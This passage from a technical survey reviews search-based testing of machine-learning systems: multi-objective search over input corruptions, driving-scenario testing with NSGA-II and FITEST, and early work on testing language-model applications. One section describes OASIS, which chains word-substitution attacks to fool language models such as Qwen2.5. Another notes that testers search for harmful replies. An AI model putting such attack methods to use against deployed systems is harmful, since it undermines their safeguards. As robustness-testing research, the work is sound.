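The choice of measure affects which combinations are on the front. In text, writing "don't" for "do not" keeps the meaning but changes the characters, while a typing error can obscure a word by changing one letter. On photographs, the SSIM and KID fronts each have 27 members, but only 4 on the SSIM front combine three corruptions, compared with 14 on the KID front.

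High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a person could still recognise the input. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that images with equal KID scores could be recognisable or not. For code, human readers in *ReCode* judged that over 90% of corrupted prompts kept their meaning, but each prompt had only one type of corruption.

The HumanEval loss is also coarse. A score of 23.2% on 164 problems is 38 correct answers, so the loss can take only 39 different values. One more or one fewer correct answer could easily put a combination on the front or take it off.

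### TESTNAV and its three rivals

TESTNAV runs NSGA-II with a population of 110 combinations and rounds every level to a whole number. Arif and colleagues compared it with three other searches:

- Random search tries the combinations in random order.
- Greedy search starts from a random combination and moves to the best neighbour, where neighbours differ by one step in one level. If no neighbour is better, it restarts elsewhere.
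- The genetic algorithm varies its candidates exactly as TESTNAV does, but ranks them by a single score.

Greedy search and the genetic algorithm both maximise min(loss, fidelity). This is the Tchebycheff method with equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), so both searches move towards the middle of the front. The paper doesn't repeat them with other weights to reach the rest of the front.

Each search could make 6,480 proposals, five times the number of possible combinations. Proposing a combination again required no new evaluation, and the main comparison counts only distinct combinations. Arif and colleagues ran every search ten times.

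### Recall of the front

Recall is the share of the true front that a search has found after evaluating a given number of combinations. The area under the recall curve summarises how early the search found the front's members. An area of 0.704 means that the search found the average member after evaluating about 30% of the space, or 384 combinations, counting any members it missed as found last. Random search should score about 0.5.

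| Benchmark and fidelity measure | Front size | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 27 | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs, KID | 27 | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Questions, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Questions, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
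| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV clearly leads on photographs, but it ranks first in only three of the eight rows. Greedy search ranks first in every row that uses BERT-F1. TESTNAV is more consistent, never falling below 0.646, while greedy search does worse than random on photographs under KID.

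Arif and colleagues conclude that Pareto search helps when the front is broad. If "broad" means having many members, the largest front is a counterexample, because greedy search beat TESTNAV on it by 0.061. The shape of the front may matter more than its size, but they don't measure shape.

TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times sooner than competing methods that also completed it. It had to test between 464 and 1,157 combinations, or 35.8% to 89.3% of the space. On average, random search completes a front of k members after k/(k + 1) × 1,297 combinations, which is 92% of the space for the smallest front and 97% for the largest. At worst, TESTNAV therefore tested nearly as many combinations as a random or exhaustive search would.

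A weighted search aims at one point on the front, so recall of the whole front is a demanding test for it. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) compared weighted and Pareto search on terms that suit a single score. They fixed the weights in advance, gave both kinds of search the same budget, and judged the Pareto search by its solution with the best weighted score. In 540 two-objective comparisons on software-engineering problems, the Pareto search NSGA-II won 421 and lost 75, even though each comparison was against the best of several weighted searches.

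The weighted searches were quicker at the start, however, and NSGA-II overtook them only with a sufficient budget. Chen and Li suggest that a weighted search can get stuck because it discards poorly scoring candidates that lie close to a much better solution. In a space of only 1,296 combinations, with a measure that rewards early finds, a single-score search has more of an advantage. This may partly explain why TESTNAV's results are so mixed.

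### Trying the fewest corruptions first

The paper also reports how many corruptions each front member combines. Of the 1,296 combinations, 20 use one corruption, 150 use two, 500 use three and 625 use all four. The remaining one is the unaltered test set. The paper's counts of front members leave it out, although no other combination should dominate it.

The table gives the expected area under the recall curve for a very simple method, calculated from these counts. The method tries all the single corruptions, then all the pairs, then the threes and fours, in random order within each group.

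| Benchmark and fidelity measure | Front members with 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 corruptions | Fewest first | Best of the four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 9 / 12 / 4 / 2 | **0.860** | 0.704 |
| Photographs, KID | 4 / 7 / 14 / 2 | **0.755** | 0.686 |
| Questions, chrF | 2 / 7 / 2 / 2 | **0.792** | 0.693 |
| Questions, BERT-F1 | 2 / 7 / 1 / 2 | **0.802** | 0.782 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 2 / 3 / 12 / 3 | 0.679 | **0.753** |
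| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 3 / 9 / 5 / 0 | **0.864** | 0.783 |
| MBPP, chrF | 1 / 5 / 13 / 5 | 0.650 | **0.697** |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 7 / 12 / 5 / 6 | **0.762** | 0.751 |

The simple order beats all four searches in six of the eight rows, and beats TESTNAV by 0.156 on photographs under SSIM. Arif and colleagues had dismissed fixed orders as ineffective because fidelity doesn't fall steadily as corruptions are added. That is true of individual combinations, but single corruptions and pairs still make up a much larger share of the fronts than of all combinations.

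The counts do support testing combinations, since a tester who tried only the 20 single corruptions would find between 4% and 33% of the front. The simple order is also slow to finish, because seven of the eight fronts include a combination of all four corruptions, which it reaches only after testing 671 others, or 52% of the space. In its best case, TESTNAV finished after testing 36% of the space.

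*TestifAI* tests every single corruption and every pair, then trains a random forest on the results to predict the remaining combinations. If corruptions acted independently, no training would be necessary, because the separate results could simply be multiplied. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate corruptions would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% correct under all three together. The forest can also learn from pairs that don't follow this rule. On five benchmarks, its average predictions over large groups of combinations were mostly within 7 percentage points of the truth, though the error reached 10.9 points where three corruptions were all severe. This is accurate enough for a general picture of a model's robustness, but a few points can decide whether a combination is on the Pareto front, and the paper doesn't test whether the forest could identify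 the combinations on it.

### Searching on one objective

Arif and colleagues also ran TESTNAV's evolutionary search with loss of performance as its only objective. The area under the recall curve was between 0.185 and 0.384, much lower than random search's. The search used its budget on heavily damaged inputs, where nearly every combination of corruptions is dominated by another that reduces performance as much with less damage to the input.

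With fidelity alone, the area was between 0.612 and 0.771, always within 0.085 of TESTNAV's. The paper says that both versions recover substantially less of the front. This can't be true of the fidelity-only search on every benchmark, because its highest area, 0.771, is above TESTNAV's highest, 0.730. On photographs, the fidelity-only search also beat greedy search and the genetic algorithm, which used both objectives.

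Measuring fidelity doesn't require running the model under test, so a tester might be able to find the whole front with fewer model runs. The tester could score all 1,296 combinations for fidelity, then run the model on them from most to least faithful. If a combination reduced the model's score to zero, the tester would have the whole front and could stop, since no less faithful combination could be more harmful. The paper doesn't try this.

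### Neuron coverage

Some older testing methods look for inputs that produce unusual activity inside a neural network, on the theory that such activity exposes errors. Arif and colleagues tried seven measures of this general kind, each as the only objective in a search on photographs. Two were measures of novelty and one was a measure of the model's uncertainty. The best of the seven was k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's normal range of output into sections and counts how many the test inputs reach.

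Under SSIM, this measure had found 90.0% of the front by the end of the search, and TESTNAV had found 99.3%. Two other measures had found only 49.6% and 58.1%. Under KID, both this measure and TESTNAV had found 99.3%. The budget was large enough to visit every combination several times, so the final figures don't show which search was quicker. Random search always finishes with 100%, and a search that ends near 50% must have kept returning to the same combinations.

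### Settings chosen with the answer known

NSGA-II has settings for its population size and for how far new candidates may differ from their parents. Arif and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings in 5,120 runs and kept the one that most often recovered at least 99.9% of the front. They tuned on the same four benchmarks that they then used for the comparison. A tester with a new model would have no known front to tune against, so TESTNAV's results could be worse there. Arif and colleagues also ran the genetic algorithm with the settings chosen for TESTNAV, which may not be the best ones for that algorithm.

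The chosen population, 110, was the largest on offer and about four times the size of the fronts on photographs. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, give a reason to expect this choice. For two artificial problems with known fronts, they proved that a population at least four times the size of the front never loses a front value once it has found one. With a population equal to the front, NSGA-II kept dropping members, and in their experiments about 20% of one front and 40% of the other were missing at any time. TESTNAV's recall counts every combination ever evaluated, so a dropped member still counts, but it can no longer serve as a parent. To set the population to four times the size of the front, a tester would need to know that size in advance.

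The tester also wouldn't know when to stop. TESTNAV had found the complete front after 464 combinations in its best case, but it needed almost 700 more in its worst case, and the tester couldn't tell from the search which case applied. TESTNAV could save more evaluations in larger spaces, such as the 46,656 combinations of six corruptions at six levels, but nobody can measure recall there without evaluating all of them.

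### Combined changes and newer models

The tests used small models that were already old in 2026. CodeGen-2B-mono dates from 2022 and RoBERTa from 2019. The results are therefore weak evidence of which combinations would harm a current model, although other work has found that combined changes can still cause surprising failures.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval with a stricter set of checks. They varied the required output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request, with three options for each. This gave only 27 combinations, so they needed no search. They compared the result of each combination with the sum of its separate effects. For GPT-4o-mini, one combination lowered the success rate by 12.2 percentage points more than that sum. GPT-4.1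 and its smaller version were resistant to the effect, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to follow a format. A combination that harms one model may therefore be harmless or even helpful to another.

Results look more dramatic in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms. The control model π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts under one change and 92.5% under another, but only 12.5% under both. The failures each change causes alone can't explain this drop, because even if they never overlapped, 62.5% of attempts would still have succeeded.

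A simpler explanation may be that the combinations made most of the tasks impossible. Five quite different control models all scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination and two similar ones. The test had eight tasks, so these scores are close to what a model would get by completing only one of them (12.5%). The benchmark's designers checked 1,648 altered tasks by hand, but each had only one change.

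### Ordering text attacks with NSGA-II

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026), also published in August, uses NSGA-II to combine whole attacks instead of corruptions. It selects three of seven existing attacks and the order in which to run them. All seven replace words in a text and use only the model's final answer. Each selected attack starts from the original text and runs only if the ones before it have failed, and all three share a limit of 1,000 queries.

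The two objectives are the attack success rate and the share of words changed, measured on 100 film reviews. The search returned a front of 11 orders, and a fixed rule chose a compromise close to the best value on both objectives and far from the worst. Chen and colleagues then used this order unchanged on four other datasets and five other models, including versions of the language model Qwen2.5. It had the highest success rate in all 20 tests, beating the best rival by 0.3 to 7.9 percentage points.

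A tester could have found the front without NSGA-II by evaluating every ordered choice of three attacks out of seven. There are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 of these, and the search used a population of 30 for 10 generations, which was enough to evaluate them all.

To see what the second objective added, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on success rate alone. Against one version of Qwen2.5, the order found by this search succeeded on 40.8% of short film reviews, compared with 42.0% for the original order. On longer texts from Yahoo, it succeeded on 27.3%, compared with 56.5% for the original. The query limit may explain the large gap on Yahoo better than the number of objectives does. Both orders include HQAAttack, which by itself succeeded on 55.8% of the Yahoo texts, but the single-objective order runs another attack first, which may use up most of the queries.

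Some of the Yahoo figures also conflict. An order that begins with HQAAttack should succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone, because the later attacks can only add successes. One such order in the paper succeeded on 49.5% of the texts, a lower rate than HQAAttack alone, which suggests that the single and combined attacks were run under different conditions.

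## Driver assistance systems: whether Pareto search covers the failures

Driver assistance systems brake, steer or park a car for the driver, and developers test them mostly in simulators, where a collision does no harm. Testers usually want to find every kind of situation in which a system fails, so that they can repair it or warn drivers. Multi-objective search has guided such tests since at least 2016. However, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argued in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that searching for the best trade-offs between objectives misses many failures, and random testing covered the failures better in their experiments.

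In these tests, the search builds each driving scenario from scratch. There is no original input to change, so there is no perturbation δ whose size could be an objective.

### A scenario as nine values

In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested an automated emergency braking system with their industrial partner, IEE. A sensor estimates the position and speed of objects ahead, a camera component decides whether an object is a pedestrian, and a controller applies the brakes.

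A scenario is a list of nine values. Four describe the surroundings: rain or snow, fog, the shape of the road and the visibility. The other five are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The surroundings alone have 11,242 combinations. Simulating each combination once, with the other five values fixed, would take more than nine days at an average of 1.2 minutes per simulation.

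The search has three objectives:

- minimise the distance between the pedestrian and the area the car's sensor can see;
- maximise the car's speed at the moment of collision, which counts as −1 if there is no collision;
- maximise the system's certainty that the object is a pedestrian.

A scenario is critical (a failure) if the distance is below 50 cm, the certainty is above 0.5 and the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. The certainty condition restricts the test to cases where the system recognised the pedestrian but the car still hit them.

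### Learned models that guide the search

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati, Briand and Stifter had already applied NSGA-II to a pedestrian detection system in 2016. They trained neural networks as surrogate models to predict the simulator's results, which replaced some of the slow simulations. The search varied only the moving objects, not the road or the weather, and it found individual dangerous scenarios without describing the conditions they shared.

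The 2018 method adds a decision tree, which sorts scenarios by checking one condition at a time, such as whether the pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h.

1. Simulate 100 varied scenarios and run NSGA-II on them for five generations.
2. Label every scenario simulated so far as critical or not, and fit a decision tree to the labels.
3. Pick out the leaves of the tree, its final groups, in which more than half the scenarios are critical.
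4. Run NSGA-II for five more generations inside each of these leaves.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical. One leaf held 230 of the scenarios, all with a curved road and a pedestrian walking fast in a certain range of directions, and 69% of those 230 were critical.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran this method and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. Plain NSGA-II produced 411 distinct critical scenarios, and the version with trees produced 731, or 78% more. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed clearly in even one value, so these totals may include many similar ones.

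The critical leaves shrank from 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last, while the share of critical scenarios inside them rose from 50% to 89%. But Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured this share on the scenarios the search had generated, which they had also used to fit the trees. A group of failures in a part of the space that the search abandoned early would hardly affect the share.

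Three engineers at IEE found the leaves useful. Many critical scenarios were on curved roads, where a pedestrian comes into the camera's view late, so the engineers considered a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning to slow down. An early set of trees had shown no problem on curved roads, which surprised the researchers. They traced this to an error in the sensor's output that had caused some collisions to be labelled as safe.

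### Why dominance stops working with many objectives

Three objectives are few enough for NSGA-II, but its ranking breaks down as the number grows. Suppose there are m objectives, independent of one another and without ties. A random candidate a beats another random candidate b on any one objective with probability 1/2. To dominate b it must win on all m, which has probability

(1/2)ᵐ = 2⁻ᵐ

| Objectives | Chance that a dominates b | Chance that either dominates the other |
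|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With two objectives, only about five of 100 random candidates are on the first front. With ten, an average of at least 90 are, because each of the other 99 candidates has only about a 0.1% chance of dominating a given one. NSGA-II then ranks candidates almost entirely by crowding distance, which favours unusual candidates whether or not they are close to causing a failure. Real objectives are often correlated, which makes the front fill more slowly as objectives are added.

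Algorithms such as NSGA-III, which MoEvA2 uses, instead spread the population over a set of directions. However, they still search for trade-offs, and a tester with many safety requirements may have no use for a scenario that comes moderately close to violating all of them. A scenario that clearly violates one requirement is more useful.

### FITEST: a separate target for each possible failure

Later in 2018, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues implemented this idea in an algorithm called FITEST, described in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*. They tested SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from IEE with four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. The features can issue conflicting commands. Cruise control may command the car to speed up to follow the car ahead, for example,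 while pedestrian protection commands it to brake. An integration component selects which command to pass on, and a wrong choice can cause an accident even if each feature works correctly alone.

The integration component is a program with many branches, and SafeDrive has five safety requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians and stopping at stop signs. FITEST treats each combination of a branch and a requirement as a separate target. A program with 20 branches would therefore have 100 targets, far too many for ranking by dominance.

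For each target, a scenario gets a score between 0 and 3, where lower is better:

| Stage reached | Score |
|---|---|
| The program hasn't taken the branch | 2 + distance to taking it |
| It has, but hasn't overridden the responsible feature with a less safe order | 1 + distance to doing so |
| It has done both | distance to violating the requirement |

The formula x/(x + 1) scales each distance to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the program takes the right branch and overrides the braking order from pedestrian protection, and the car passes 3 metres from the pedestrian. The score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the car passes at 1 metre, the score is 0.5, and if it hits the pedestrian, the score is 0.

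In each generation, FITEST keeps only the scenario closest to each target not yet reached. When a scenario reaches a target, the algorithm archives the scenario and removes the target from the search. The population therefore shrinks as the search goes on, which saves simulations.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST 20 times on each of two versions of SafeDrive, for 12 hours per run. They counted a failure only if the responsible feature met the requirement when it ran alone. The table gives the average number of failures found with the full score and with two simpler ones.

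| Score | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, override and requirement | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branch and requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branch only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The full score found more than twice as many failures as either alternative. Even the simplest score covered every branch of the program, so reaching a branch isn't enough to expose the failures in it. The researchers showed four of the failures to IEE's engineers, who had not known about them and could see how to fix them.

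All three scores ran inside FITEST, so the table shows the value of the middle stage (the unsafe override) but not whether separate targets work better than a Pareto search. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues left out rival algorithms partly because of how long they take to run. MOSA, which FITEST extends, needed more than 24 hours for ten generations with its usual population of 50.

FITEST also stops searching for failures on a target after finding the first one. That gives engineers an example of each kind of failure, but not the range of speeds, positions and timings over which it occurs.

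### A line through a region of failures

The criticism by Sorokin, Safin and Nejati concerns this range. They argue by comparing the dimensions of two sets, and a made-up example with two inputs shows how the argument works.

Let v be a car's speed and t the moment at which a pedestrian steps out, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the closest distance between them is

d = |t − 0.5| + 0.2v

The tester minimises the distance d and maximises the speed v, and a scenario is a failure if d is below 0.4 and v is above 0.5. At any speed, d is smallest when t = 0.5. The Pareto set is therefore the line t = 0.5, and the scenarios on it between v = 0.5 and v = 1 are failures.

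Over all speeds, failures cover a quarter of the input space, while the line has no area. At v = 0.6, for example, the system fails for every t between 0.22 and 0.78. The pedestrian steps out early at t = 0.3, but t = 0.5 dominates that failure because the distance is smaller at the same speed. A search that converges on the front will drop the early scenario, as well as the late one at t = 0.7, although they may expose different faults. Candidate D in the loan application was lost in the same way.

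Sorokin and colleagues state the general case. With m objectives, the Pareto front has at most m − 1 dimensions, so it can't cover failures that fill an m-dimensional region, however good the search is. Failures easily meet this condition. Any rule of the form "closer than a given distance and faster than a given speed" is enough.

They make the same claim about the inputs, that the Pareto set always has fewer dimensions than the input space, but this isn't true in general. For example, the two inputs could be the coordinates of a point, and the three objectives its distances to the corners of a triangle. Every point inside the triangle is in the Pareto set, because moving closer to one corner always means moving away from another, so the set has two dimensions, as many as the input space. The claim is more plausible when there are fewer objectives than inputs, as in their driving experiment.

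The argument also describes only the solutions a search ends with, but a tester can keep every failure found along the way, including those the search later discards. Any finite set of tests has zero area, whether it comes from NSGA-II or random sampling. Coverage therefore depends on how the tests are spread, which only an experiment can show.

### Random testing against NSGA-II

The first system in the experiment was an industrial valet-parking system, which drives a car to a parking space by itself. A scenario has three inputs: the car's speed, the speed of a pedestrian who crosses its path, and when the pedestrian starts walking. The two objectives are the distance to the pedestrian, adjusted to favour cases where the pedestrian is in front of the car, and the car's speed at the closest point.

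With only three inputs, Sorokin and colleagues could map the failures directly. They simulated 25 values of each input in every combination, or 15,625 scenarios, and recorded which ones failed. They then scored each search by its coverage inverted distance (CID):

CID = (1/|Z|) · Σ min ‖z − a‖₂

Here Z is the set of failures on the grid, |Z| is the number of those failures, and the sum runs over all z in Z. The minimum is the distance from each z to the closest failure a that the search found. A lower CID means better coverage.

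In the made-up example, suppose there are four known failures, at v = 0.6 and v = 0.9, with t = 0.3 and t = 0.7 for each speed. A search that finds a hundred failures on the line t = 0.5 has a CID of at least 0.2, because every point on that line is at least 0.2 away from each known failure. A search that finds two failures, at v = 0.75 with t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, has a CID of 0.15.

The comparison included random testing, NSGA-II and OMOPSO, an algorithm that moves a swarm of candidates towards the best ones found so far. It also included a version of NSGA-II that added distance from earlier tests as an objective and replaced the most dominated candidates with random ones in each generation. Each search had 2,000 simulations and ran ten times. The table gives the average CID for three definitions of failure, from the loosest to the strictest.

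| Definition | Failures on the grid | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with novelty | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 558 | **0.073** | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 90 | **0.171** | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 62 | **0.272** | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the best average in every row. Its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant for the loose and medium definitions but not for the strict one. (The paper's introduction counts the medium definition as a tie, which disagrees with its own statistical tests.)

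NSGA-II found far more failures than random testing. In one run with the loose definition, it found 429 and random testing found 89. But its failures were bunched together, while those from random testing were spread over the whole region.

The second system classified handwritten digits. The search bent the strokes of a digit 5 and tried to minimise both the classifier's confidence margin and the brightness of the image. Random testing covered the failures better than NSGA-II in about 98% of paired comparisons between runs, under all three definitions of failure. But this test suits random search, because 18% to 27% of the grid points were failures and were easy to hit by chance. The failure definitions also depended only on the margin, so the brightness objective could lead the search towards dim images that were no closer to failing.

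The paper reports that random testing won under 11 of 12 definitions of failure, but there seem to be only six definitions, each counted once for NSGA-II and once for OMOPSO.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether evolutionary search finds more varied tests than random search. *Can Search-Based Testing* cites one on each side, but neither compared its results with a map of the actual failures. That map is the new study's main strength, but it is hard to reproduce for larger systems. The emergency braking system has nine inputs, so testing 25 values of each would require about 3.8 trillion scenarios.

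Sorokin and colleagues also don't examine what caused the failures. They assume that failures spread over a wider region have more varied causes, which is reasonable, but all 89 failures found by random search and all 429 found by NSGA-II could come from the same fault.

### How soon the first failure appears

The paper concludes that Pareto search is still the better choice for finding a single failure quickly. The table shows the average iteration in which each search found its first failure in the valet-parking system. The last column is calculated from the share of grid points that failed, assuming that an iteration is 40 simulations, the size of NSGA-II's population.

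| Definition | NSGA-II | Random, reported | Random, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 4.5 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Strict | 3.4 | 10 | 6.8 |

Under the loose definition, 3.6% of scenarios fail, so random testing should need about 28 simulations to find one. The reported 5 iterations would mean well over a hundred simulations, which is very unlikely as an average of ten runs. Perhaps an iteration meant something different for random testing. NSGA-II's first population is close to a random sample, so the search contributes little to its early success under this definition.

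If the calculated figures are right, NSGA-II is clearly quicker than random testing only for the strict definition, under which 0.4% of scenarios fail. This is expected, because random testing finds common failures quickly, so guidance helps only when failures are rare. Many driving systems fail far less often than this one, so the advantage could be larger for them.

### DeepJanus and the edge of the failing region

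One reply to the criticism is to reward a search for finding something new. NSGA-II with novelty does this. It closed 61% of the gap to random testing on valet parking and 44% on digits, but didn't beat random testing on either.

Its two additions come from DeepJanus, a tool introduced by Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. DeepJanus has a different goal, which is to find the boundary between inputs that a system handles correctly and inputs on which it fails. Each candidate is a pair of similar inputs, m₁ and m₂, and the search has two objectives:

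- maximise the distance from the pair to its nearest neighbour in the archive, minus k times the distance between m₁ and m₂, where k is a small constant;
- minimise e(m₁) · e(m₂), where e is positive if the system behaves correctly and negative if it fails.

If the product is negative, the pair straddles the boundary, and DeepJanus sets the value to −1. For example, a pair with e values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.03, while pairs with 0.3 and −0.2 or 0.3 and −0.9 both score −1. Once a pair straddles the boundary, a worse failure doesn't improve this value, and only the first objective can still improve. This removes the preference for the most severe failures that concentrates an ordinary Pareto search in one part of the region.

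DeepJanus adds a new pair to the archive if it is far enough from the pairs already there. If it is too close to one of them, DeepJanus keeps whichever of the two has the more similar members. In each generation, the tool also replaces some of the most dominated candidates with new ones made from different starting inputs.

A boundary has one dimension fewer than the region it encloses, so a given number of tests can cover it more densely. In the pedestrian example, a tester who knew the whole edge of the failing region could infer that the scenarios inside it fail too, but this would be wrong if the region had gaps where the system works.

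Riccio and Tonella tried DeepJanus on good and poor versions of two systems, one of which was a simulated lane-keeping car whose inputs are road shapes. They trained the poor version on a single winding road and the good one on 30 further types of road. The boundary of the good version consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads, with curves tighter than American highway guidelines allow. The boundary of the poor version included many ordinary roads.

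The other system was a digit classifier, and its good version was 99.11% accurate on normal test images. People looked at 90 misclassified digits from the boundary of that version and still recognised 69 of them as the original digit. Testing at the boundary can therefore reveal weaknesses that are not apparent from the accuracy figure.

Sorokin and colleagues didn't test DeepJanus itself, because their measure counts coverage of the inside of the failing region as well as its edge. They found that DeepJanus's methods for keeping a search varied were not enough to make NSGA-II cover the inside.

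### Failures that belong to the simulator

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator rather than the driving system. On one road with three curves, the same lane-keeping system kept the car in its lane in the Udacity simulator but not in BeamNG or Donkey. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore run every scenario in two simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, has four objectives: how far the car strays from the middle of the lane in each simulator, the difference between these two distances, and how much the scenario differs from earlier tests.

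A scenario fails if the car strays by more than 2.2 metres. Suppose the car strays by 2.5 metres in the first simulator and 0.4 in the second on road A, and by 2.4 and 2.3 metres on road B. Only road B fails in both simulators, but it doesn't dominate road A, because the car strays further on road A in the first simulator. The Pareto ranking can therefore keep roads that fail in only one simulator, and MultiSim removes them at the end. A search that maximised the smaller of the two distances would rank road B above road A.

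The researchers ran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid if the car failed every time. Across three lane-keeping systems, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searches in one simulator.

The share of failures that were valid depended heavily on the pair of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99% for one system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. The best pair for the third system was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%, and a tester couldn't have known this in advance.

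The comparison with single simulators is also biased towards MultiSim, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators before the check and had to recur in only one more, while failures found with a single simulator had to recur in two. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. For the first system, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. For the third, two of the three pairs found considerably more than any single simulator.

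### SimFusion: more failures, not always more evenly spread

Running every scenario in two simulators takes a lot of computing time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead choose between a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, realistic one for each scenario. They first run several hundred scenarios in both and train a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. The search then uses NSGA-II and sends a scenario to the fast simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8.

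The study tested two driving systems in three situations: a pedestrian crossing the road, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a highway. The table gives averages over six runs and counts only failures that also occur in the realistic simulator. To measure variety, the study grouped similar failures from all the methods into clusters. "Evenness" is an entropy score that is higher when a method's failures are spread more equally over the clusters.

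| Situation | Method | Tests | Failures | Clusters reached | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Realistic only | 360 | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Pedestrian | SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% | 43% |
| Cut-in | Realistic only | 320 | 129 | 83% | 32% |
| Cut-in | SimFusion | 305 | 177 | 100% | 34% |
| Highway | Realistic only | 70 | 16 | 77% | 48% |
| Highway | SimFusion | 118 | 44 | 88% | 58% |

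On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate model, a method derived from the 2016 approach.

The reason for the gain is unclear. In the cut-in test, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the realistic simulator and still found more failures, so saved time can't explain the gain there. On the highway, most of the improvement came from mixing the simulators, and the classifier added the rest. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier because SimFusion found 22% more failures on the highway than a version that picked the simulator at random, but that implies the random version found about 36 failures, compared with 16 for the realistic simulator alone.

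The fast simulator also misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of its passing scenarios in the realistic simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed.

SimFusion reached the most clusters in all three situations, which gives some support to the idea that a Pareto search can find varied failures. In the pedestrian test, however, its failures were spread much less evenly than those from the realistic simulator alone, similar to the bunching in the valet-parking experiment. The clusters also contain only failures that at least one method found, so a region that all of them missed doesn't lower any method's score. All the methods used the same evolutionary search, and none sampled scenarios at random, the approach that had covered failures best in 2024.

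## Applications built on language models: failures against variety

A driver can ask a voice assistant for an Italian restaurant in many ways, and none of them is the original version. A tester can therefore write each request from scratch, as with the driving scenarios, with no perturbation δ to keep small. Rando and colleagues explain why a size limit also makes little sense when the tester is looking for harmful answers. Image attacks need a limit because the correct answer depends on the input. An attacker who turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". Instructions for a violent crime, however, are harmful whatever the user typed.

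Failure is harder to recognise in free text than in a class label, so most testers use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether a reply is acceptable. As in driver assistance, testers also want to find many kinds of failure rather than many rewordings of a request that exposes one fault.

### STELLAR: a request as a list of features

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe a testing tool that they developed with the carmaker BMW. Its search works on a description of the request instead of the words themselves. The description has three groups of features:

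- content, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the rating;
- style, such as politeness, slang and how directly the user asks;
- perturbation, such as missing words, fillers like "hm", or words replaced by others that sound the same.

STELLAR turns each feature value into a number. If a feature's values have a natural order, the number is the value's position, counting from 0, divided by the number of values. With possible ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4 = 0.25. For values without an order, such as "bar" and "hospital", the number is the value's position in the list. For navigation requests, 13 features give about 11.7 million combinations.

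The search runs as follows.

1. Draw 20 random lists of features.
2. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
3. Have a language model, the generator, write a request that fits each list.
4. Send the requests to the system and score its replies.
5. Recombine and mutate the lists, test the new ones in the same way, and use NSGA-II's ranking to choose which to keep.
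6. Repeat from step 5 until the time runs out, then report every failure found along the way.

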